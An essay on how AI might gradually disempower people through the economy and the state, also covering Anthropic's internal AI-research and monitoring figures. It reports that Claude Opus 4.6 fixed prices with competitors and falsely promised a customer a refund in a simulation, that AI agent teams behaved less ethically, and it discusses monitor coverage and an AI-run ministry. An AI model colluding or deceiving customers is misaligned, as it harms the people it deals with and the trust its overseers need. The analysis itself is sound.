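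Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Kulveit and colleagues say that even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people to compete economically, and that this helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. But Agustina Paglayan found in 2022 that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary education after internal conflicts because they wanted to teach the next generation to obey. These governments were afraid of their people, as the sultan of Oman was. AI could also reduce this fear by helping police predict protests and stop them early.

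A state may fail to correct a bad economy, because the economy also affects the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem, but citizens who used to fund the government would now depend on it for money, while the government would depend on the companies. If it later cut the payments, citizens could not threaten to stop working or paying taxes. Companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep their taxes low, which would leave them more to spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy, culture and the state to weaken one another in this way, because influence over one helps to gain influence over the others.

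### The intelligence curse and the ascended economy

Drago and Laine describe much the same process in terms of investment. Suppose a government that cares only about revenue can spend $100,000 on a child's education and collect an extra $150,000 in taxes over her working life. It will pay for the education, but not if AI reduces the extra tax to $50,000. They use this example to answer the claim that teaching is safe from automation because parents will always want human teachers. They accept that parents will want them but doubt that anyone will have a financial reason to fund the schools. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, and expect it to be the stronger of the two because AI, unlike oil, will not run out.

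Drago and Laine expect office-based companies to hire fewer juniors first, then dismiss the ones they have, and gradually replace managers with AI too. In a few companies, the board might replace the chief executive with AI. They admit that this last step is speculative, and they expect regulation, trade unions and sceptical managers to slow the earlier steps.

Scott Alexander imagined the end of this process in 2016, in *Ascended Economy?*. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer wants to drive her child to football practice. To increase profits, the company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Finally, it sells its batteries only to other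 automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but hardly any of it serves people.

A steel company that buys mining robots and a robot company that buys steel could in principle trade with each other forever. Something similar happened by accident in 2011, when two Amazon booksellers used software to price a book about fly genetics. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price 27 percent above the first's, so both prices kept rising. The higher price passed $23 million before a person noticed and reset it.

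Alexander didn't think such loops would be common. People founded the first companies to sell things to other people, and later companies sell to those companies, so nearly all demand should trace back to what some person wants. One of his readers added that even if AI made almost everyone obsolete, the few million people who owned the machines would be extremely rich and would still want things. This answers the fear of a pointless economy well, but it offers little reassurance to people who don't own the machines.

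Alexander was more worried about regulation. Companies already look for loopholes in laws that reduce their profits, and an automated company would have no scruples except those programmed into it. Regulating it would therefore become the same problem as building Friendly AI. But he doubted any of this would happen, because he expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone built a whole economy of such companies.

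### Shares, votes and time

People could keep their influence by owning the companies that replace them, but this might not last. During the Industrial Revolution, landowners stayed rich while their share of the country's wealth shrank. Most people also own too little to begin with. The poorer half of American households hold about 1 percent of the country's shares, so ownership would protect them only if somebody gave them more.

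Votes are a better defence, because citizens don't have to be useful to vote. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight in wars, yet governments in rich countries spend about 8 percent of national income on their pensions. This is strong evidence that democracies also look after people who aren't productive. But pensioners have allies, because nearly every worker has parents and expects to grow old. If AI did all the work, everybody would be in the pensioners' position, and the money would come from a few companies whose owners might not want to pay.

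Another objection is that AI systems could represent people. If everyone had a loyal adviser far cleverer than any politician, it would surely warn them that they were losing control. Drago and Laine want something like this, where each AI system serves an individual user. Kulveit and colleagues reply that loyal AI is not enough. A shopkeeper's adviser might correctly tell her to dismiss her staff because her competitors are about to dismiss theirs, and every competitor's adviser might give the same advice.

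This reply is less convincing if the advisers can also negotiate with one another. They could help shopkeepers and voters agree on a rule that leaves them all better off, which people often fail to do because bargaining among millions is slow. People would have to reach this agreement while they still had enough power to enforce it, and companies would probably have better advisers than their former employees would.

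*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because AI companies need customers, investors and public order, and mass unemployment could threaten all three.

Adoption may also be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In a survey they cite, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it had assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect more and more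 human work to consist of supervising AI.

If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and change the law. Slow adoption doesn't fully resolve the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise, because their scenario assumes gradual change, and a change that takes forty years can be harder to resist than one that takes four. But a government with more time to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds has less excuse for failing to do so.

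### How much AI research does AI do?

AI laboratories are adopting AI much faster than most employers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but was not fully autonomous in any area.

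This is a very fast change, but the figure has serious limits. Anthropic derived it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to assess AI's work is risky. Anthropic also makes the product it is measuring, and its staff are better at using it than almost anyone, so the figure is a poor guide to what a bank or a hospital will do.

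Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to improve on this through extensive access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

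*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, such as the share of a laboratory's research spending that goes to capital. An accountant could check that share more easily than a model's assessment of who led a project.

Anthropic also published figures on supervision. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Mint reports that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 to people. Business Today says the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.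 People therefore see about one in every one to two million through this channel.

Employees also supervise agents in their ordinary work, so they see more than this. But supervision takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck in programming at Anthropic. This bottleneck gives Anthropic a reason to let AI do more of the reviewing.

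### Shops and teams run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let staff talk it into discounts.

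In a second trial later that year, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper an AI boss. The shop did much better, but the boss contributed little to the improvement. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found that simple procedures, such as checking an item's cost before quoting a price, helped more. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a similar machine in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away nearly everything.

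Being too generous may be only an early fault. In February 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model agreed with its competitors to keep prices high, and it told a customer it would refund her but didn't. The test isn't a fair comparison with the office shop, because it was a simulation with an unusually blunt instruction. But it illustrates one of Kulveit and colleagues' claims, that where a market already rewards bad behaviour, AI may respond to the reward more effectively than people do.

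In a 2026 study, Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some for an imaginary consultancy and others for an imaginary software company. The teams achieved the business goals better than the single agents but behaved less ethically, even though the individual models were well aligned.

Division of labour may be part of the reason. If one agent decides to hide a fee and another writes the price list, the second may never learn that there is anything to object to. Most of Milgram's participants also carried on when somebody else gave the shocks. Twelve invented tasks can't show how common the problem is, but they are better evidence that well-meaning officials can form an uncaring bureaucracy than the Foresight Institute had when it said so in 2009. They also suggest that developers who test models one at a time will miss some of what those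 models do together.

### When the institution is the AI

A ministry whose AI systems draft its rules, collect its taxes and direct its police would be both an institution and an AI, although people who compare the two usually treat them as separate things and use one to learn about the other. The ministry would already have the legal authority and weapons that an AI in most takeover stories has to steal, and it would have few officials who could refuse an order.

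The history of states and firms is a worse guide to a ministry that no longer needs people than to today's governments, because that history depended on human officials, who helped cause Mao's famine but also kept Hitler from destroying Germany's factories.

A ministry's AI systems could obey their operators perfectly and still fail the public. A good constitution would not help if the systems carrying it out had goals of their own, so a Friendly Government would also require solving the alignment problem.

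Anthropic is already a partial example. In one week in July 2026, about 12 percent of the computing power behind its AI-driven research went to safety work. AI therefore does some of the research on how to keep AI safe, and the company depends partly on Claude to find Claude's own faults.
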